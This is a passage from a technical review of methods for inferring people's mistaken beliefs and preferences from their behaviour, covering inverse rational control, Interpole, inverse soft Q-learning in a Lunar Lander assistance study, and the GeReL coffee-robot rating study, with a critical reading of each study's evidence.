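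Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this path in their own words. The model and the participants had the same three leading explanations, and both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. Temptation explains the path only if the café is attractive enough to be worth the detour but not so attractive that she could have walked past the donuts safely, and few combinations of values meet both conditions.

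In a third experiment, participants saw someone choose the donut shop twice and the café once. A model that doesn't allow for inconsistency infers that this person prefers donuts. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, because the café visit involved a detour that looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of the 50 participants, 27 (54%) also judged that the person preferred the café. This is compatible with an even split, so the result mainly shows that people do not simply count choices.

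Evans and colleagues avoid the impossibility theorem about unknown planners by allowing only a few ways of planning. But any bias missing from their list will be mistaken for a false belief, an odd preference or noise. They too use human judgements as the standard, and they say that finding an alternative is a priority.

### A forager with the wrong idea of how food appears

The student's mistake about the trucks is a false belief about the state, whereas Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) infer false beliefs about the dynamics in *Inverse Rational Control*. They developed the method for neuroscience, where the subjects are often animals that cannot report their beliefs.

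The test task has two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, at fixed rates. Each box shows one of five colours, and redder colours mean food is more likely but not certain. The forager can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest in the middle. It gains 1 for food and a small reward for resting, and loses 0.3 for each press and 0.2 for each of the two steps between the boxes.

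Wu and colleagues simulated a forager that knew the structure of the task but assumed the wrong probabilities. In the first box, food appeared with probability 0.15 per time step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the forager assumed 0.2 and 0.1. If it ignores the colours, then three steps after emptying the box it estimates a 44% chance of food, while the true chance is 37%. After a long wait, its estimate settles at 67%, while the true chance is 75%. The forager therefore overestimates the chance of food early on and underestimates it later, although it reasons correctly from its own assumptions. Wu and colleagues call such behaviour rational but not optimal.

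An observer who sees the cues and the actions has to estimate three things together: the rates the forager assumes, the rewards and costs as it feels them, and its belief about each box at every moment. The rates and costs are fixed numbers, written together as θ. The beliefs b change at every step. For a given θ, the probability of the forager's actions is

P(actions | θ, cues) = Σ Π π_θ(a_t | b_t) · P_θ(b_{t+1} | b_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

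The product is over time steps, and the sum is over every possible history of beliefs. The first factor is the planner's probability of taking action a_t when its belief is b_t. The second factor describes how the belief changes after the next cue, o_{t+1}.

The estimation alternates between two steps, a procedure called expectation–maximisation:

1. Starting from a guess at θ, solve the planning problem for a forager with those numbers, and use its actions and cues to work out how probable each belief was at each moment.
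2. Holding those probabilities fixed, adjust θ so that the actions become more probable, then return to the first step.

Each round improves the fit until it reaches a local maximum, which may not be the best fit overall. Wu and colleagues divide the forager's confidence in each box into a limited number of levels to keep the calculation manageable.

The method approximately recovered the forager's parameters from 5,000 time steps of simulated behaviour, and its estimates of the moment-to-moment beliefs correlated strongly with the true ones. The varied record helps because the forager faces the same waiting time with many different colours, so the observer sees it make many different decisions, while Ana and Ben made only one.

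Some of the old ambiguity remained. Wu and colleagues describe the remaining error as higher expected rates of food appearing, offset by a higher cost of pressing the button. A forager that expects more food should press more often, but a higher cost should make it press less, so the two changes partly cancel out. When Wu and colleagues simulated a second forager with the estimated parameters, it chose its actions with similar frequencies, spent similar amounts of time at each location and waited about as long between presses. They present this as confirmation of the method, but it also shows that two foragers with somewhat different beliefs and costs can be hard to tell apart by their behavior.

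### From simulations to monkeys and people

A task with two boxes and a few actions is far simpler than most movement. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to a virtual-reality task called "catching fireflies". A target appears briefly on the ground, and the subject steers towards where it was and gets a reward for stopping close enough. There are no landmarks, so subjects have to track their position from how the ground seems to flow past. Someone who misjudges how far a push on the joystick turns them will end up in the wrong place.

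Solving a new planning problem for every guess would take too long, so Kwon and colleagues trained one pair of neural networks to plan for the whole family of possible subjects. The networks take the subject's assumed dynamics, noise and rewards as an extra input, and training draws new values for every trial. The observer can then adjust those inputs until the networks' actions match the subject's. Because the observer cannot know exactly what the subject perceived, the method averages over many simulated perceptions.

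The recovered numbers closely matched the true ones, again for simulated subjects. These subjects came from the same family of planners that the method searches, so the test shows that the method works for that kind of planner, but not that monkeys or people plan that way.

*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) reports that the fitted model captured monkeys' behaviour on the task. The fit suggested that when the joystick behaves unexpectedly, monkeys change how much they rely on what they see, and that they value targets straight ahead more than those to the side.

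Chen, Noel and colleagues, in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, fitted the model to 14 people with autism and 25 without. Those with autism took more sharply curved paths. According to the fitted models, they had lower estimates of how fast they were turning and a lower subjective cost for moving the joystick. No single parameter clearly separated the groups. A weighted combination separated them better, and the assumed effect of the joystick on turning contributed most to it. With at least eight parameters and only 39 people, a fitted combination will separate the groups to some extent by chance.

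The fitted models reproduced both groups' paths, but Chen and colleagues report no independent measure of what participants believed about the joystick. Asking participants might not have provided one, because few people could say how many degrees they expect a given push to turn them, even if they steer as though they knew. That belief is much harder to put into words than "the robot gets stuck on hardwood".

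Another way to check an inference method is to test it on people whose goals are known. In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, researchers told human participants which of two control objectives to pursue. They confirmed that their analysis could identify the objective from behaviour before they applied it to monkeys. The study concerns goals, but researchers could test beliefs in a similar way by teaching people false dynamics and seeing whether the method recovers them.

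Researchers can also check these inferences against brain recordings. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) uses inverse rational control to study how behaviour and neural activity together can reveal an internal model. *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* finds that monkeys foraging between boxes rely on an internal prediction of reward, which depends partly on how long they have waited. Prefrontal cortex activity carried information about the variables that predict reward and also predicted the monkeys' choices.

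The macaque study also shows why a good fit to behaviour is not enough to establish what an animal believes or values. Foragers often divide their choices between places in proportion to the rewards they have found there, which is called matching. A simulated monkey can produce matching by switching boxes after a certain number of failed presses, without any model of how food appears. Fitting a planner to such an animal will still produce estimates of believed rates and costs, but they may not correspond to anything the animal represents.

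Researchers are also applying this kind of modelling to eye movements. The review *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a task in which people watch two locations where the probability of an event keeps changing. Where they look depends on their current belief about the next event rather than on what the picture looks like. The review presents inverse modelling of natural behaviour as the next step for the field.

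### Doctors who trust a test too much

*Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) presents Interpole, a method that works without the planner and reward that inverse rational control needs. Interpole estimates how a decision-maker updates beliefs, possibly with bias, and which beliefs lead to which actions.

Their main case is the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. At each visit, a doctor considers how likely it is that the patient is functioning normally, has mild cognitive impairment or has dementia. These three probabilities define a point in a triangle. The method finds a typical point μ_a for each action a, such as ordering a brain scan, and assumes that the doctor usually takes the action whose point is closest to the current belief b:

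π(a | b) = exp(−η · ‖b − μ_a‖²) / Σ exp(−η · ‖b − μ_a′‖²), summing over every action a′

A higher η makes the doctor more consistent. The doctor updates their belief by Bayes' rule, but with their own assumptions about how the disease progresses and how reliable the tests are.

A simulated doctor shows why those assumptions matter. This doctor underestimates how often a test misses the disease, and tends to declare a patient healthy after two negative results. Interpole correctly finds that the doctor waits until they are about 90% confident. A rival method estimates the test's true reliability and assumes the doctor knows it. It predicts much the same behaviour, but puts the threshold at about 70%, which makes the doctor look careless. A hospital that relied on this estimate would try to raise the doctor's standards, when it needs to correct their overconfidence in the test.

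Hüyük and colleagues also applied Interpole to records of 1,737 real patients. In 6.5% of cases, a late scan immediately led to near-certainty that the patient was deteriorating, which suggests that doctors could have diagnosed the patient earlier. About 19% of scans may have been unnecessary, because no result would have changed the estimated belief much. Both figures depend on estimated beliefs, because the records do not contain the doctors' real ones.

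Interpole has no reward function, so it cannot explain why a doctor's threshold is where it is. A doctor might order few scans because of their cost or because an early diagnosis seems to offer little benefit, and the method would find the same boundary in either case. Hüyük and colleagues say they are describing how someone effectively behaves and do not claim to identify real intentions.

Hüyük and colleagues asked nine clinicians how the results should be presented. All nine preferred a display of estimated beliefs to a plain list of tests and results, and seven found the decision boundaries clearer than a reward function. Their answers don't show whether the estimated beliefs matched what any doctor had thought about a patient.

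## Lunar Lander: learning a player's mistaken physics when the goal is known

The rules of a video game define success, so if a player who knows the rules keeps crashing, an agent can treat the reward as known and try to work out what the player believes about the physics. Hospital records, by contrast, do not show how a doctor weighed the cost of a scan against the benefit of an early diagnosis.

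Reddy and colleagues call their method inverse soft Q-learning. The agent watches a person perform tasks whose rewards it knows, and looks for beliefs about the dynamics that would make the person's actions nearly optimal. It can then use those beliefs to interpret the same person's actions in a task whose reward it doesn't know. The agent also has to know the true dynamics or learn them separately.

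### From button presses to believed physics

An agent can learn the true dynamics by recording states, actions and next states, and fitting a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It can't learn the player's believed dynamics this way, because the record contains the next state that occurred, not the one the player expected. The agent has to infer the expected state from the button the player pressed.

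The inference uses noisy rationality with β = 1, so the probability π(a|s) of each action is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). With R as the known reward of the task, the action values satisfy:

Q(s,a) = Σ T_H(s'|s,a) · [R(s,a,s') + γ · V(s')], summing over every next state s'

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), summing over every action a

The first line is the soft Bellman equation. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) is the value of the best action in s. In the soft version, the other actions also raise V(s). If two actions are worth 5 and 0, V(s) is 5.01, and if both are worth 5, it is 5.69. The equation connects belief to behaviour because any change in T_H changes the action values and therefore the probability of each button press.

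An agent could guess T_H, solve the whole planning problem for that guess, check the fit and start again. Reddy and colleagues avoid this by searching for the beliefs and the action values at the same time. Each task i has its own action values Q_i, because its reward differs, but all tasks share one T_H. The agent minimises

−Σ log π_i(a|s), summing over every recorded action in every task

subject to δ_i(s,a) = 0 for every task, state and action, where

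δ_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) − Σ T_H(s'|s,a) · [R_i(s,a,s') + γ · V_i(s')]

Minimising the first expression makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. The constraint requires the action values to match those a planner with beliefs T_H would calculate. Without it, the agent could give a high value to whatever the player pressed and learn nothing about the physics they assumed.

Enforcing the constraint exactly is difficult, so the method charges a penalty for breaking it:

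cost = −Σ log π_i(a|s) + (ρ/2) · Σ δ_i(s,a)², with the second sum over every task, state and action

The constant ρ sets the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the action values can stop matching any consistent physics, and if it is too large, the search gives too little weight to the player's actions. When states are continuous, the agent cannot check every one, so it samples states and actions from random play. It also assumes that each action has one certain outcome, so the sum over next states has only one term. In a published review for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one referee called the penalty method "rather inefficient and unstable", though still sound.

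### Why one task is not enough

Knowing the reward is not enough to identify the belief. Suppose a player on a grid always has to reach the top-left corner. Reddy and colleagues point out that the agent could explain the player's behaviour by assuming the player believes every action leads to the best possible next state, here the corner. No button press would then be a mistake. Assuming the player believes that only the buttons they actually pressed lead to the corner would fit the behaviour even better, but would be just as uninformative.

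The first remedy is to observe several tasks, because the player has the same beliefs about the buttons whichever square is the target. If each of four buttons has one certain outcome, the player can expect to reach at most four squares with one press from any position, so the agent cannot explain their behaviour towards 49 targets by assuming they expect to jump straight to each one. But a belief that "left" moves them up one square explains why they press "left" whenever the target is above them.

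The second remedy, the action intent prior, assumes that the player expects a button to do what some real action does:

T_H(s'|s,a) = Σ T(s'|s,a_int) · f(a_int|s,a), summing over every action a_int

Here a is the button the player pressed, and a_int is the one they would have pressed if they had known the true dynamics. The agent learns f, the probability of each intended action given the button pressed. On a seven-by-seven grid with four actions, this reduces the number of independent probabilities to learn from 9,408 to 588.

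The prior suits a player who has mixed up the controls, but it excludes many other false beliefs. When the robot vacuum is stuck on hardwood, no command moves it, so the prior cannot represent its owner's belief that it will keep driving. For the parcel robot, the true probability of damage is 0.1 in the open and 0 under cover, and the prior allows only weighted averages of the two. It could represent Ben's belief that the probability is 0.05, but not Ana's belief that it is 0.5.

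The agent also has to be right about the reward. Ana's and Ben's choices show only that the probability of damage multiplied by its penalty is 6, so an agent that wrongly assumes a penalty of 24 will conclude that both of them put the probability at 0.25. One of the NeurIPS referees asked how anyone would get a person to pursue a specified reward outside games. Even in a game, the agent could mistake a player who prefers hovering to landing for one who misunderstands gravity.

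### Simulated players with the wrong controls in mind

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated players, whose beliefs they could set and then compare with the estimates. Each of the 49 squares on a seven-by-seven grid was the target of one task. One player mixed up the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, so they might always expect "left" to move them down. Another mixed them up differently in different squares.

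The estimates became more accurate as the number of tasks increased, and the agent learned the uniform scrambling much more easily than the confusion that varied by square. The action intent prior helped with the uniform scrambling but had mixed effects with the varying confusion. The agent had 1,000 demonstrations for each task, far more than most people would be willing to give.

In a second simulation, a player used four arrow keys to move a point to a target. The keys changed the point's velocity, and the point kept moving after the player let go. The player believed that the keys moved the point directly and that it had no inertia. This exaggerates people's common tendency to underestimate inertia. As a result, the point swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The method recovered both mistakes without changing the part of the physics that the player had right.

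The third simulation tested whether estimating a player's beliefs about the dynamics helps the agent infer what the player wants. The player had uniformly scrambled buttons, and Reddy and colleagues estimated the player's beliefs from tasks with known rewards. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward, trained a policy on it, and measured how much of the true reward the policy collected. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed with the true dynamics but succeeded with the estimated beliefs. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than random but much worse than this two-stage approach.

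One referee considered the comparison with standard inverse reinforcement learning unfair because the methods make such different assumptions. The two-stage method does have an important advantage, since its data include the player performing tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues report that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice this usually made the correct beliefs too difficult to learn.

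All of these players also chose almost optimally given their false beliefs, as the method assumes. Human players may make mistakes for other reasons.

### Twelve people try to land

In Lunar Lander, the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task. The agent had access to the reward function, which included a large bonus for landing between the flags, a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds, and smaller penalties for speed, tilt and moving away from the site.

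Twelve people learned the rules, practised for 9 to 18 rounds, and then played 45 rounds alone and 45 with assistance. Reddy and colleagues varied which came first, so that practice would not favour either condition.

Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, govern the game's physics. The agent could run the game with any settings but had no equations for it, so Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of settings and fitted a probability for each. Game speed mattered much more than the other six settings. The researchers then varied speed alone and found that a game slower than the real one best explained the players' actions. In a slower game, the forces are weaker and the lander moves less from one moment to the next. Players often crashed into the ground, as if they underestimated gravity.

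The assistance, called internal-to-real dynamics transfer, takes three steps each time the player presses a button:

1. Use the fitted physics to predict the next state the player expects from that button.
2. Use the real physics to predict the next state after each available action.
3. Carry out the action whose predicted result is closest to what the player expects.

If a player on the grid presses "left" in the belief that it moves them up, the agent moves them up. Formally, it chooses

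a* = the action a that minimises KL( T_H(s'|s,a_h) ‖ T(s'|s,a) )

where a_h is the player's button press and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities for the next state. The agent does not need to know which landing site the player is aiming for. If it could always match the expected state exactly, the player would in effect be playing the game they thought they were playing. Often no available action matches it exactly, and the agent has to settle for the closest.

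With assistance, players succeeded significantly more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed significantly less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). Reddy and colleagues plot each player's rates in the appendix but don't print averages. With 12 players and two conditions, the F values imply that the average change in each rate was about three times its standard deviation across players. The lander's average speed fell by 30%, and players went from switching actions 18 times a minute to 84.

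Players also rated statements about each condition from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Average when playing alone | Average with assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
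| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The last two rows are the study's best evidence that the agent had learned what players expected. Although the agent was overriding their button presses, players agreed much more strongly than without assistance that the lander did what they intended. Their ratings of whether it carried out their actions, without the word "intended", did not change significantly. The first row is a useful check on the results, because even with assistance the average player did not agree that they had avoided crashing.

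### False belief or slow reactions?

Reddy and colleagues had no independent record of what the players believed, so they could not check the fitted physics directly. They argue that its success in assisting players gives confidence in its accuracy. But a slower lander is easier for almost anyone to fly, including someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts too late.

Suppose a lander descends at 4 metres per second, and firing the engine reduces its speed by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 4 metres to stop. A player who knows this but reacts a quarter of a second late fires the engine at a height of 3 metres and crashes. A player with instant reactions who thinks the engine reduces the speed by 2.67 metres per second every second also fires at 3 metres and crashes. An agent whose model doesn't include reaction delay will attribute both crashes to false beliefs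 about physics.

The model in the Lunar Lander study has no such delay, although an earlier method for brain–machine interfaces included a delay in what the user sees. Reddy and colleagues blame the crashes partly on the "relatively fast pace of the game". A referee asked whether the grid players played badly solely because they could not choose the right actions in time. Those players were simulated, but the question is worth asking about the 12 people.

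Experiments could distinguish slow reactions from a false belief. At 8 metres per second, the lander in the example needs 16 metres to stop. The player with slow reactions fires at 14 metres, and the player with the false belief fires at 12. A simpler test would pause the game until the player chose each action. Slow reactions would then no longer matter, but a false belief would still lead to bad choices.

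A third explanation, offered in the published paper, is that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much mental effort. Such a player could correctly state the engine's strength and still fly as if it were stronger. Reddy and colleagues asked players to rate how well they understood the physics, but report no questions about what players expected the lander to do. Showing players a paused game and asking where the lander would be a second later would have been a partial check.

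Better play with assistance does not prove that the agent has correctly identified a player's mistake. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) describes a variant of Lunar Lander in which the agent assumed that players misjudged the craft's tilt. It estimated each player's error and exaggerated the on-screen tilt indicator to compensate. The average tilt fell significantly, F(1,11) = 6.30, p < 0.05. Assistance also helped in the study that attributed bad landings to mistaken physics, though people may well misjudge both tilt and physics. Reddy acknowledges that the improvement in the tilt study may have come from something other than more accurate beliefs.

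The dissertation also describes a copilot that learns from feedback to adjust players' actions, assuming little about how they behave. Players with this copilot also switched between actions faster than those flying alone, which helped them keep the lander steady. The rise from 18 to 84 actions a minute is therefore weak evidence that the assistance worked by correcting for a false belief.

The reason for players' mistakes may not matter much if an agent only has to help them land in the same game, but it matters if the agent uses the fitted physics elsewhere. If the players' real problem was slow reactions, the fitted physics will mispredict what they do in a paused game, and an agent that relies on it there will infer the wrong goals. Explaining the physics to the players would not help them.

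### What the method needs

The method depends on having few parameters to learn. Reddy and colleagues say that their models of believed dynamics had at most seven parameters in continuous tasks, although the moving point had eight, and that learning larger models would require better ways to rule out spurious explanations. Seven game settings can describe a player who thinks gravity is weak, but not one who thinks the left thruster fails near the ground.

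It also assumes that beliefs stay fixed. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for someone who has practised with a robot and still finds it hard to control. The ratings from solo play give this some support, since the average player slightly disagreed that they had improved. With assistance, players felt they had improved a lot, so their beliefs may have been changing while the agent relied on a fixed estimate of them.

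For each new player, the agent used physics fitted to the pooled solo rounds of the previous players, so the estimate was not personal either. Reddy and colleagues then fitted each player's own rounds separately to verify that the result was the same. Pooling made the study practical with few rounds per person, but the study therefore did not test whether the method can tell one person's beliefs from another's. One would also expect all players to share a result if the game were simply too fast for people.

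### Later work on shared control

Lunar Lander with assistance is an example of shared autonomy, in which a person and a machine control something together. Recent work has focused on what the operator wants to reach rather than on how they think the machine moves. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control* (title shortened), a 2026 paper on remote manipulation, presents a method that infers the operator's goal from their gaze and the robot arm's motion, and gives the robot more or less control depending on how certain the inference is. The method cut the time to retrieve an object by at least 61% and the operator's control input by at least 60% compared with two other methods.

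Goal inference can go wrong when the operator misunderstands the controls. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) describes a standard algorithm that infers the goal from each input by assuming noisy rationality, so it treats a mistaken belief about the joystick as random error. An operator who thinks pushing forward raises the arm will push forward to reach a high shelf, and the algorithm will assign a higher probability to goals straight ahead.

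The 2024 analysis also finds that this kind of assistance changes the system the operator controls. The algorithm accumulates evidence about the goal, so an operator who changes their mind has to outweigh the evidence from all their earlier actions. If each push towards a cup doubles the odds that they want the cup, then after 20 pushes the odds are about a million to one, and it takes 20 equally informative pushes towards a plate to make the two goals equally likely again. An operator who understands the unassisted arm perfectly may therefore have false beliefs about how it behaves with assistance, and an agent that infers their beliefs from unassisted control will miss those false beliefs.

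Two other papers try to make the machine easier to understand. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot moves to show which goal it has inferred, because users otherwise keep steering after it has inferred their goal correctly. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) conveys the robot's intent through how it responds to the operator's input, and reports better task performance and closer agreement between human and robot in user studies. The Lunar Lander agent instead changes the player's actions to compensate for their mistaken beliefs about the physics, without trying to correct those beliefs.

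## The coffee robot: learning beliefs and values together from ratings

In Lunar Lander, the agent knew what counted as a good landing and only had to learn what players believed about the physics. An agent that cleans a house or fetches coffee usually doesn't know its owner's goals or beliefs at first, so it has to estimate both from the same evidence. That evidence can be ambiguous, as Ana's and Ben's choices were.

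### Learning about a forest that nobody enters

An early attempt, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, estimates the demonstrator's reward, the believed dynamics and the real dynamics together, by making the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible:

P(demonstrations) ∝ Π π(a|s; r_H, T_H) · T(s'|s,a), multiplying over every step

The first factor is the probability of the person's action, which depends on their reward and their belief. The second is the probability of what happened next, which depends only on the real dynamics.

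Herman and colleagues mainly wanted to learn from less data. Demonstrators go where they want, so their records contain few examples of what happens elsewhere. But an agent can also learn from the places they avoid. In the test, a simulated traveller crossed a satellite image divided into squares. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise took the traveller to one side of the intended direction. In forest, it succeeded with probability 0.3. A traveller who knows this will often take a longer route over open ground, and an agent that sees the detour can infer that the forest is hard to cross, even if no demonstrator has tried to cross it.

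The method estimated 45 transition parameters along with the reward. It predicted the traveller's behaviour better than two methods that estimated their transition model from the observed moves alone, and it needed far fewer demonstrations. The advantage also held on a second satellite image.

This reasoning only works if the traveller is right about the forest. If the traveller merely fears forests, the agent will learn something false about the terrain from the detours. In their experiment, Herman and colleagues assumed that the traveller's believed dynamics matched the real ones. They raised the problem of false beliefs but did not test their method on a traveller who held any, and they suggested separating believed from real dynamics in future work.

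### How a rating depends on a belief

Gong and Zhang addressed false beliefs with a method called Generalized Reward Learning (GeReL). It learns from ratings because non-experts often cannot demonstrate a task well. The robot performs a set of random runs, a person rates each one, and the method estimates both what the person values and what they believe the robot's actions do.

The reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, such as whether the robot is wet:

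r_H(s) = w · Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) is the list of features and w contains their weights. GeReL represents uncertainty about the weights with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. It learns the mean of this distribution and uses a preset spread.

It represents the believed dynamics with a Dirichlet distribution for each state-action pair. A Dirichlet is a distribution over possible probabilities. If carrying coffee under an umbrella can only end in a spill or no spill, a Dirichlet with parameters 2 and 8 gives a spill an average probability of 0.2. Parameters of 20 and 80 give the same average with much less uncertainty.

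Gong and Zhang assume that people rate a run by comparing it with what they expected the robot to do. The predicted rating is

rating = top rating × (π(a₁|s₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(aₙ|sₙ))^(1/n)

where π is the policy the person expects, given their reward and their beliefs. The formula multiplies the probabilities of the robot's n actions and takes the nth root, which gives their geometric mean. Without the root, longer runs would always get lower ratings. Actual ratings vary around this prediction with Gaussian noise.

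Suppose the top rating is 10 and the goal is directly above the robot. The robot presses "up" three times and moves up three squares. Someone who understands the commands might have expected those presses with probabilities 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.504 and its cube root is 0.80, so the predicted rating is 8.0.

Someone else has the same goal but thinks "up" and "down" are swapped. They expect the robot to press "down", so they give the three "up" presses probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The cube root of their product is 0.063, so the predicted rating is 0.6. An agent that assumes this person understands the commands can only explain the low rating by concluding that the person wants the robot to go down.

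The formula has two odd features. The rating is based on the commands the robot gave, regardless of their results, so the second person gives 0.6 to a robot they have just watched climb towards the goal. A real observer might well raise the rating or give up the false belief. The formula also lowers the rating when several options are good. If a goal is up and to the right, "up" and "right" may be equally good, so the person expects each with a probability of at most 0.5. A robot that makes only such moves cannot score above 5.

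### Fitting the two together

GeReL then runs this reasoning backwards. In each round, it:

1. Draws many combinations of reward weights and believed dynamics from its current estimates.
2. Computes, for each combination, the policy that the person would expect and the rating they would give to each run.
3. Compares these predictions with the actual ratings.
4. Shifts its estimates towards the combinations that predicted the ratings well.

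This is variational inference, which replaces an intractable posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as possible. With Θ for the believed dynamics, GeReL maximises

L(q) = E_q[ log p(ratings | w, Θ) + log p(w) + log p(Θ) − log q(w) − log q(Θ) ]

The first term favours combinations that predict the ratings, and the others penalise estimates far from the priors p(w) and p(Θ). The method estimates the average from a limited number of samples, which makes the estimate noisy, so Gong and Zhang use a standard correction that reduces its variance without changing its mean.

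To keep the calculation manageable, they also treat the weights and the beliefs as independent in q. If the evidence fixed only the product p × D, the person could be like either Ana or Ben. But a distribution that treats p and D as independent cannot allow for both people without also allowing for someone with Ana's p and Ben's D, which the evidence rules out. It will therefore tend to settle near one combination and look more certain than the evidence justifies.

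### Swapped commands on a grid

Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL on a seven-by-seven grid, with a rewarding location in one corner and a penalty in another. One simulated person thought "up" and "down" were swapped. Another believed the controls were rotated, so that "up" moved the robot left, "down" moved it right, "left" moved it up and "right" moved it down.

They compared GeReL with three other methods. The first was a version of Herman and colleagues' simultaneous estimator, which they adapted to ratings. The second was a version of GeReL with the beliefs fixed, and the third was maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that learns from demonstrations. The second and third methods used the true dynamics and assumed that the person knew them. Lower numbers are better throughout.

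| Method | Swapped: reward error | Swapped: belief error | Swapped: policy error | Rotated: reward error | Rotated: belief error | Rotated: policy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 12.61 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Simultaneous estimator | 16.43 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 17.62 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| GeReL with beliefs fixed | 26.72 | 0.56 | 1.46 | 23.96 | 0.91 | 1.43 |
| Maximum entropy | 23.32 | 0.56 | 1.68 | 28.02 | 0.91 | 1.55 |

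The reward and belief errors are distances between the estimates and the truth. The policy error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the behaviour the person expected and the method's estimate of that behaviour.

Compared with assuming the person's beliefs are correct, GeReL reduced the belief error by about 90%, but the reward error by only about half. If the reward distance covers all 49 squares, GeReL's typical error is still about 1.7 per square, where the weights range from −5 to 5. Yet it predicted the expected behaviour almost perfectly. This fits the earlier result that many rewards lead to the same behaviour even when the agent knows what the person believes. GeReL recovered which places were good and bad, which is enough to navigate this grid, but it did not measure precisely what the person wants.

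Gong and Zhang attribute the simultaneous estimator's larger errors to its use of the soft Bellman equation, which smooths out differences in value. GeReL also had an advantage in this test because the simulated ratings were generated the way it assumes, from a Gaussian centered on a rating based on the person's true reward and false belief. The comparison therefore shows how GeReL performs when its model of the rater is right.

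GeReL can separate belief from reward using runs that visit many squares. Suppose one person wants the robot in the top right corner and thinks the commands are swapped, while another understands the commands and wants it in the bottom right corner. From most squares, both expect "down" or "right". But once the robot reaches the top row, the first person expects only "right", while the second still expects "down" as well. The choice between a covered and an open route offers no comparable way to distinguish Ana from Ben.

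### Two robots and an umbrella

For the user study, Gong and Zhang chose a task in which a robot buys coffee and takes it to someone's office. If it rains, the robot can get wet or use an umbrella, but it may spill the coffee while holding one. The best choice depends on how likely a spill is and how much it matters that the robot stays dry.

Gong and Zhang expected the robot's appearance to influence what people believed about it, so one group saw a humanoid and the other a mobile robot. Both robots performed the same runs, but the researchers specified that the humanoid was less likely to spill. They limited the runs to seven (eight in the later dissertation) so that participants would not learn much about the robot during the experiment.

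They recruited 20 people for each robot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They excluded anyone who took less than three minutes or failed a check, a run of random actions that should have received the lowest rating. This left 12 people in each group.

Before seeing any runs, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Question | Mobile robot | Humanoid | p-value |
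|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is the robot to spill the coffee while using an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot being wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

The humanoid group thought a spill was more likely, although the researchers had made it less likely. The group also cared more about the robot getting wet. They gave the humanoid low ratings for going without an umbrella in the rain and for carrying one in the sunshine, while the mobile robot received fewer low ratings.

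The sunny runs help separate belief from value. An umbrella has no benefit in sunshine, so a low rating there probably reflects the fear of a spill. The rainy runs then show how much of that risk the person would accept to keep the robot dry. But the sunny runs only reveal the probability of a spill multiplied by how bad a spill would be. Concluding that the groups differ in their beliefs requires a further assumption, such as that people value the coffee equally whichever robot carries it.

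GeReL generally estimated that people thought the humanoid was more likely to spill than the mobile robot, and that they cared more about the humanoid getting wet. Both estimates matched people's answers to the direct questions. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct estimated that they cared more about the mobile robot getting wet, the opposite of what they had said.

Some invented numbers show how such a reversal can happen. Suppose everyone counts a spill as a loss of 10, and the agent knows this. The humanoid group thinks the probability of a spill is 0.4, and the mobile group thinks it is 0.2. If both groups are barely willing to have the robot use an umbrella, a wet humanoid must count as a loss of 4 and a wet mobile robot as a loss of 2. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.3 for the mobile robot. An agent that assumes people know this infers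 losses of 1 and 3, and concludes that people would rather keep the mobile robot dry.

### How much the coffee study can support

Unlike the Lunar Lander study, this one compares inferred beliefs with what people said they believed. Asking them was feasible because only one probability was in doubt.

However, this comparison tests only whether GeReL got the direction of two differences between groups right, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Gong and Zhang ran GeReL separately for each participant, so they could also have tested whether its estimates were higher for people who thought a spill was more likely. They report only the differences between groups, so the study doesn't show that GeReL can recover an individual's belief, which a household robot needs to do.

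The differences between the groups are also fragile. Each group had 12 people, and their total scores on the first question differed by 8 scale points, so slightly different answers from a few people could have removed the gap. Neither result would be significant at a threshold of 0.025, which is the usual 0.05 halved to allow for two tests. The researchers also excluded 16 of the 40 people they recruited, and a different exclusion rule might have changed the averages.

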